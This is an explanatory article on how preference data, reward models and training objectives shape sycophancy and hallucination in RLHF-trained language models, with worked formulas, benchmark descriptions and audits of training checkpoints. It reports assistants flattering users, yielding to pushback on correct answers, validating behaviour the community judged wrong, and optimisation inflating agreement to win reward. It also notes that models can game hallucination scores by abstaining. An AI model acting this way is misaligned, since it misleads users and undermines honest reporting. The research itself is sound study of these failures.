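# Reducing hallucination and sycophancy in RLHF models by changing the preference data, the reward or the training objective

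## How preference training works and how hallucination, sycophancy and helpfulness are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying recent AI systems. RLHF and related methods shape much of how assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude respond. These assistants sometimes state false things with confidence, which is called hallucination, and sometimes agree with or flatter a user who needs correcting, which is called sycophancy. To reduce either, a developer can change the examples and labels the model learns from, the reward that scores its answers, or the objective that limits how much training changes the model.

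### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

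The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces most of that change in format. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. Preference training follows, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. The datasets have grown quickly. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later models followed, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million comparisons, then a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds.

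Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A person or another model supplies the label. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. This matters for hallucination because a labeller can pick the clearer of two false answers and the pair will still count as good data.

Hallucination and sycophancy can both begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy they measured was already present by the end of SFT.

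### From comparisons to a reward

An invented case will make the mathematics easier to follow. A user writes that they are fairly sure Sydney is the capital of Australia, and asks in what year it became the capital. The model might give any of three answers:

- **Agreeing:** "Yes, Sydney has been the capital since 1901."
- **Correcting:** "The capital is Canberra. Parliament moved there in 1927."
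- **Abstaining:** "I don't know which year that was."

To train on judgements about such answers, developers usually fit a reward model, which gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a numerical score *r(x, y)*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, link scores to labels in the usual way, with the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

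$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the agreeing answer scores 1 and the correcting answer 0.5, the formula predicts that labellers will choose agreement about 62% of the time. Training runs this in reverse: it adjusts the scores until the labels that people actually gave are as probable as possible.

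The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so no particular score means "true". If labellers even slightly favour answers that agree with the user on questions like this one, the reward model learns that preference too.

### From a reward to a policy

The model in training is the policy, a probability distribution π over answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before preference training, normally the SFT model. For each prompt, the standard objective is to choose the policy that maximises

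$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

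With the prompt held fixed and dropped from the notation, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities again sum to one. To see why this is optimal, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. (Some papers write β for the reciprocal of this coefficient, among them Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.)

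Suppose the reference model gives the agreeing answer 50% of the time, the correcting answer 30% and the abstaining answer 20%. The table applies the formula to several invented rewards.

| What the developer does | Rewards (agree, correct, abstain) | β | Agree | Correct | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: reference model | none | none | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Trains on labels that favour agreement | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
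| Changes the data: labels favour correction | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1 | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Changes the reward: subtracts 1 for agreement | 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Changes the reward: 0 if false, 1 otherwise | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| Changes the objective: larger β | 1, 0.5, 0 | 4 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Changes the objective: smaller β | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Changes the data and uses a smaller β | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 18% | 81% | 1% |

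Better labels help, but with β at 1 the policy still agrees about as often as it corrects, because agreement was more likely than correction in the reference model. Raising β limits the damage from a bad reward, but as long as agreement earns the highest reward, no value of β brings it below its initial 50%. Lowering β makes the result better if the reward is right and worse if it is wrong, as the last two rows show, so the effect of changing the objective depends on the reward.

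The rule that gives zero to false answers and one to all others makes corrections more frequent, but it also makes the model say "I don't know" more often, which matters for helpfulness. Corrections and abstentions earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays at three to two.

The reward also cannot raise a probability of zero, because it only multiplies the probabilities the reference model already assigns. If the reference model has never learned about Canberra, no reward will make the correcting answer appear, and abstention is the best answer left. New examples can supply the missing fact. All this describes the ideal policy π*, which real algorithms only approximate. They adjust billions of shared parameters, so training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

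Developers have several ways of putting the idea into practice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. Write h(y) for β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward that the policy itself implies for an answer y. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, what remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly:

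$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest gradients on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Plain DPO has no separate reward to edit, so a developer has to change the preference pairs or β instead.

Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without further training of the policy. With four draws and labels that favour agreement, it returns the agreeing answer to the Sydney prompt whenever at least one draw produces it, which happens 94% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N also reweights the reference model, with a larger N having much the same effect as a smaller β.

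GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an online method, meaning it samples fresh answers from the current policy during training. As Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the algorithm draws a group of answers for each prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, again with a KL penalty. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the algorithm favours none of them.

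### What counts as hallucination, and what as sycophancy

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed more than once. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. This led to a distinction between intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which cannot be verified from the source. The meaning of "extrinsic" shifted again when people began asking models questions without a source document. Chen and colleagues use it for output that cannot be verified from the training data, and in practice they test answers against retrieved documents.

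An answer can be true and still be unfaithful to the source the model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but still counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination a benchmark adopts determines what it measures. Here the term covers both contradicting a supplied source and stating false facts. The Sydney example and most attempts to reduce hallucination by preference training concern false facts.

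Sycophancy also has a broad sense and several narrow ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the word for any unwanted seeking of human approval. In factual sycophancy, the easiest kind to define, the model accepts a user's claim that anyone can check and find false. Opinion sycophancy concerns matters with no agreed answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines it as moving from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own.

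Social sycophancy is a subtler form, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define in *Social Sycophancy* as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up. In one of their cases, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. OpenAI's GPT-4o absolved the poster and called the intention to clean up commendable. A human replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins.

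The agreeing answer about Sydney is sycophantic because it endorses the user's false belief, and it hallucinates because it invents a date. A model that names Canberra but gets the year wrong hallucinates without being sycophantic, while one that overpraises a weak poem can be sycophantic without making a false factual claim. The abstaining answer is a borderline case. It makes no false claim, but the phrase "which year that was" leaves the user's belief about Sydney uncorrected, and Cheng and colleagues count uncritical acceptance of a user's premise as a form of social sycophancy.

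### Counting errors in long answers

A biography of several paragraphs is rarely all true or all false, so researchers split it into single claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this method in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split the text into "atomic facts" (short sentences that each contain one piece of information) and had annotators check these against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Researchers commonly define the hallucination rate for long answers as one minus the FActScore.

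The average covers only the prompts a model chose to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining more or by giving fewer facts. They also found that accuracy falls towards the end of an answer, which suggests that stopping early is an easy way to raise the score.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tried to close that gap. Their measure skips advice, opinion and other material that nobody could verify, and checks the remaining claims against Google results. It then combines precision with a form of recall. If an answer makes *n* claims and the search results support *S* of them, then

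$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with a score of zero when S is zero. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage, and Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers on that type of task. Take K as 14. An answer with 20 claims, 14 of them supported, has a hallucination rate of 30% and an F₁ of 0.82. An answer with four claims, all supported, has a hallucination rate of zero and an F₁ of 0.44. Judged on errors alone the second answer wins easily, though most readers would have learned more from the first.

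VeriScore is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where GPT-5 extracts and checks the claims. Because K depends on which answers are being compared, scores from different papers can't be compared directly. VeriScore also counts a claim as unsupported whether the search results contradict it or leave it undecided. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided, often because a claim was too vague or the search had found nothing on part of it. A hallucination rate based on VeriScore therefore includes many claims that may be true, and a model can lower it by mostly stating facts that are easy to find online.

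### Counting errors in short answers

For a question with one short answer, the grader marks each reply as correct, wrong or abstaining. Chen and colleagues do this on the test sets PopQA and GPQA, after telling the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

A fall in the hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model has learned which questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 right and 60 wrong, and never abstains. After training with one method, it gets 38 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 32. After training with another, it gets 20 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 50. Both methods halve the hallucination rate, but the first also raises accuracy on attempted questions from 40% to 56%, because the model abstains mostly on questions it would have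 got wrong. The second leaves that accuracy at 40%, because the model abstains on half the questions regardless of whether it would have got them right, and its users lose 20 correct answers.

As a check, Chen and colleagues run the same questions again and instruct the model to make its best guess. If accuracy holds up, the knowledge is still in the model and only its tendency to answer has changed.

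### Testing for sycophancy

Researchers mostly measure factual sycophancy with two kinds of test, and Sharma and colleagues used both on five assistants. In a pushback test, the model answers a question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers count how often the model apologises for a correct answer, and how often it then switches to a wrong one. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a stated-belief test, such as the Sydney prompt, the user offers an opinion before the model answers, for example that they think the answer is X but are really not sure. The researchers then compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain question. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer in this way lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

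A weakness of pushback tests is that a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. SycEval, a later test that Yang and colleagues use, addresses this by counting changes from right to wrong (regressive) separately from changes from wrong to right (progressive). Its rebuttals also escalate in four steps, from simple disagreement to a rebuttal with a citation. A citation can give the model a better reason to change its answer than simple disagreement does, so a training method that stopped it from yielding to either would make it worse.

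The usual test of sycophancy on opinions comes from earlier work by Perez and colleagues. The user gives a short biography that includes their views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. The score is the share of replies that match the user's side. Choosing at random would score 50%, so a score of 50%, not zero, indicates indifference to the user's views.

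Social sycophancy cannot be scored against a set of correct answers, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with people. On open-ended requests for advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. On forum posts where the community had found the poster at fault, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average. Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human reply as the right one, and what counts as excessive validation is open to dispute, since some people asking for advice need comfort.

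These tests measure different things. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, was the least sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison and the most sycophantic in SycEval's, so a drop in sycophancy on one test is poor evidence of a drop on another.

### Measuring helpfulness

Counting correct answers and supported claims detects some of the damage a training change can do. To look for wider damage, researchers also use win rates and skill benchmarks with checkable results. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure win rates. Each gives the model a fixed set of requests, and a second model, the judge, chooses between the model's answer and one from a baseline model. Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests. For skill benchmarks, Chen and colleagues use GSM8K and Minerva for mathematics, BBH for other reasoning, HumanEval and MBPP for code, and IFEval for following precise instructions, such as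 starting each sentence with the letter g.

Win rates can be misleading because a judge can share the faults under study. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting among the things that sway people who compare answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A judge with the same preferences would give a model a lower score for dropping flattery or padding. When a win rate falls after training to reduce these faults, skill benchmarks help explain why, since a correct solution to a mathematics problem scores the same with or without flattery.

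## Do human preferences teach sycophancy? Audits of datasets and training stages

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that labellers like to hear that they are right, so they choose agreeing answers a little too often. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, and training amplifies the labellers' slight preference. If this is correct, the place to intervene is the preference data or the reward that developers derive from it. But if a model is already sycophantic before preference training, intervening there comes after the problem has developed.

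### The origin of the standard account

Sharma and colleagues supplied the main evidence in 2023. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the labeller's choice. It predicted held-out labels with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

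Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of what people chose, although its ranking depended on the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. No single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can turn a small preference into a large one, as Shapira and colleagues prove in general terms. Suppose agreement wins 56% of comparisons between answers that are alike in everything else. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. In the ideal policy this multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.24/β), which is 1.3 when β is 1 and about 11 when β is 0.1. Real answers are seldom alike in everything else, and when the answer that corrects the user is also more truthful, the reward for truth counteracts this effect.

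To see which pull is stronger, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources (including a podcast on health fads) and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for comments. The truthful answers corrected the user, either in a few words or with an explanation of why they were wrong. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers drew 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

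The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers also judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because these workers were not the mistaken users, the experiment mostly tested whether people can tell a sound argument from a plausible one, and it provides little evidence about whether they enjoy flattery. For developers, this suggests giving labellers expertise or fact-checking tools and including reasons with the corrections in the data.

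Optimising against such a reward had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model, using up to 32 samples, made the model less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the poem errors became more common, and the model increasingly gave kinder reviews of arguments the user claimed to like. Both methods used the same reward model, so the outcome must also depend on how the developer optimises and which prompts they use.

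Sharma and colleagues also built a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation. Selecting answers with this version gave consistently less sycophantic results. In a harsher test, they sampled from a model instructed to be sycophantic and selected the best of 4,096 answers to the hardest misconceptions. With the ordinary reward model, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers. The ordinary reward model did reduce sycophancy overall, but by much less than a better one could have.

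Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and they name pretraining and SFT as likely contributors. In their summary, they call sycophancy "likely driven in part" by human judgements. Many later papers that cite the work omit this qualification.

### Agreement with users who are right

A labeller who prefers "Yes, that's right" to a needless quibble may be doing the job well. The 2023 regression treated agreement and truthfulness as separate, additive features, so it could not show whether labellers preferred agreement more often when the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) centres its audit on the distinction between agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one.

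Their grader is a language model that first gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

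Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the grader on 41,783 interactions from three datasets. HH-RLHF, which Sharma's team had used, comes from crowd workers who judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own questions to two models, usually different ones, and vote for an answer. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and Bhattacharjee's team split these choices into pairs. The "gap" in the table below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

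| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
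| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the overall preference for agreement was slight. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, a wider margin than for valid factual claims. Their preference for validation also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

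Bhattacharjee's team suspect that the labeller's role matters, because Arena voters pick a personal favourite while Community Alignment annotators may judge with values in mind. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who wrote the prompts and which models wrote the answers. In the Arena, a validating answer may sometimes win because a better model produced it.

The audit therefore weakens the claim that people reward flattery across the board. It suggests that developers could check the gap for each kind of claim before training and reweight the data only where labellers prefer agreement with claims that should be corrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when labellers are usually right to prefer agreement, a model trained on their choices may learn the broader lesson that agreement earns reward. They could not measure how often this happens because they examined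 the labels without training a model on them.

They did train models in a second experiment, about labels from an AI judge. The team started with 3,602 values that researchers had observed in conversations with AI, such as empathy and supportiveness, and searched for 20 especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a scoring rubric for each value. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

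They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for 1,000 steps with GRPO under each rubric, then repeated the run with a rubric that favoured the opposite of the value. They tested the results on SycoDrift, their set of 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.9% with their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. The rubric that emphasised the value produced the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the average gap was still widening at the end of training, up from 1.66 points halfway through.

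A neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so the opposite rubrics improved on it by only about one point. When the team chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. An ordinary-looking rubric can thus teach sycophancy by accident, but the three-point effect came from searching for bad cases in one small model. Checking a rubric for phrases that reward deference is still worth doing because it takes little effort. Some of the problem arises after training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 finished models.

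### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic during that stage. Few developers publish the intermediate checkpoints needed to check this, but Yang and colleagues used three model families that have them, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They used SycEval to test whether each checkpoint yielded to rebuttals, questions from Perez and colleagues to test whether it sided with the user's opinions, and measures from Cheng and colleagues to test for social sycophancy. SmolLM3's preference stage used APO, a relative of DPO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, followed by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores answers by automatic checks.

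| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
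| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The large increases in social sycophancy happened during SFT.

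The 92% figure somewhat understates the later stage's contribution on the opinion test, because an indifferent model would score 50%. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 had reached 83% of its post-DPO level by the end of SFT. OLMo 3 had reached 68% of its final level. Most of OLMo 3's remaining increase came during RLVR, which added 11.7 points after preference training, so a developer who checked only the preference stage would have missed it.

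The effect of SFT was also mixed. On the rebuttal test, all three base models scored worse than their SFT versions. But SmolLM3 also went through mid-training, an extra stage on a smaller body of selected text, which lowered its rate to 24.5%. SFT then more than doubled that rate.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a direction in its activations that separates answers that agree with the user from answers that disagree, and they measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three families. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

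This part of the study deserves less weight than the checkpoint scores. Typical examples from the top-scoring datasets of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are arithmetic problems about a Mr Johnson, with nothing sycophantic in them. The team derived the direction from prompts that open with a personal biography, so it may partly track text about named people. They acknowledge that persona datasets tend to score high and that a high score does not prove a dataset causes the behaviour. Within the preference pairs, chosen answers scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three families, as expected under the standard account.

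They recommend starting earlier, with the selection of data for pretraining and SFT. The checkpoint scores support this for social sycophancy in particular, because the behavior is already present before preference training and a developer who changed only the preference pairs would be trying to reverse it.

### A case where preference training did the damage

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the same stages of OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and got a very different result. The rate at which the model abandoned a right answer rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then held steady through RLVR. For Tülu 3 they found a slight fall at DPO, in line with Yang's result.

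Differences between the tests explain at least part of the disagreement over OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly, then challenged the answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagrees. SycEval's rebuttals often include an invented justification or citation. OLMo 3's rate of giving way to them on medical questions was already 86.7% after SFT, which left little room for an increase. After DPO, that rate fell to 82.2%, while the rate on mathematics, which had more room to increase, rose from 46.9% to 53.5%, so averaging the two subjects hides most of the change.

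For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer. They assumed the larger model's answer would be better, and nobody compared the two. Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on Blank's test. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%, far below the rate after SFT.

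DPO's objective explains how this can happen. If one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. Whatever the first model does more often than the second therefore earns a reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 further versions with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the sycophancy of the trained models.

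Hardly any of this shows in the data. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. An audit of labels like the one at Meta would probably have passed this dataset as safe. The team also tried filtering, but removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible had little effect. They estimate that a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset at random without reducing the sycophancy.

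Blank's team recommend using teacher models of similar sycophancy for the chosen and rejected answers, which in practice can mean letting a judge pick from a large pool of models. Training on pairs made that way increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. The training objective also matters. Six other methods that learn from contrasts between answers did as badly as DPO or worse, while SFT on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO.

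These details also limit what the stage audits can show about *human* preferences. A GPT model judged the pairs for Tülu 3, SmolLM3's preference stage drew on the Tülu 3 mixture, and OLMo 3 combined the size-based pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Yang's title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, is fair for those recipes. But the experiment involved hardly any human preference labels, so it can't rule out that labels like those Sharma's team studied teach sycophancy.

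### Separating deference from capitulation

Some of the remaining conflict comes from treating two behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguished between a model deferring to a claim in the prompt and capitulating after it has answered. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the network.

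Suppose a model favours Canberra over Sydney by 3 units of log-odds, and a user's remark that the answer is Sydney shifts it 2 units towards Sydney. The model still answers Canberra, but if its lead had been only 1 unit, the same shift would have changed its answer. The number of changed answers therefore depends on both the strength of the user's influence and the size of the original lead. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied this lead by 2 to 20, so a tuned model may change its answer less often than its base model even when the user's claim influences both equally. The larger lead also makes the tuned model's wrong answers harder for the user to correct.

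Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes, and post-training mostly kept that order but widened the differences. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that researchers could test mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint capitulated more often than its base at the same level of certainty. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, it grew at each stage.

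This partly reconciles the studies. Yang's team used opinion questions, which measure agreement with a view stated in the prompt, and their base models often agreed. SycEval measures both agreement and capitulation, because half its rebuttals come before the model has answered and so work as claims in the prompt. That may be one reason base models scored so badly on it. Blank's test measures only capitulation, and the preference stage can have a large effect on it or almost none, depending on the training recipe.

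Findings still conflict on how readily base models change their answers. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and tuned versions of five models misleading cues, including a suggested wrong answer. Four of the base models almost never followed them. Llama 3.1's base version switched to the wrong answer in 11 cases and its tuned version in about 5,950. In Yao's experiments, base models changed their answers more readily than tuned ones when the prompt contained the claim. Yao and colleagues suggest that the results are compatible because a base model can weigh a claim without yielding to it, but that doesn't explain why base models changed their answers more readily than tuned ones in one study and not in the other.

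Models start giving in to bare objections during post-training, so better SFT conversations and preference pairs are natural ways to prevent it. Deference to claims in the prompt is already present in the base model, so developers have to use post-training to correct it.

### Production assistants and inherited habits

The checkpoint studies mainly concern models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the same effects on firmness and influence, so size alone may not matter much. The training method is a bigger difference between these models and commercial assistants. The families with a published checkpoint for each stage (OLMo, Tülu and SmolLM3) learned preferences from a fixed set of pairs. Claude 2 learned by online RL against a learned reward model, which gives more opportunity for answers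 that score too high to become more frequent as training proceeds. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through RL, but with automatic checks. The researchers tested other families, such as Qwen2.5, only as base and finished models. No checkpoint study therefore isolates the effect of RL against a reward learned from people, or of a reward for users' approval, which was at issue in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The studies are therefore weak evidence that human preferences contribute little to sycophancy in commercial assistants.

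Much of the SFT data for the open models came from stronger models that had already been through preference training. If those models learned sycophancy from human preferences and passed it on through their answers, a small model would show it at SFT, before seeing any preference pairs. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility and say that their evaluation cannot detect it. As a preliminary check, they scored the Stanford Human Preferences datasets along their sycophancy direction and found lower values than for either the SFT or the preference data. This does not rule out inheritance, since one would expect the same result if the model-written answers carried sycophancy.

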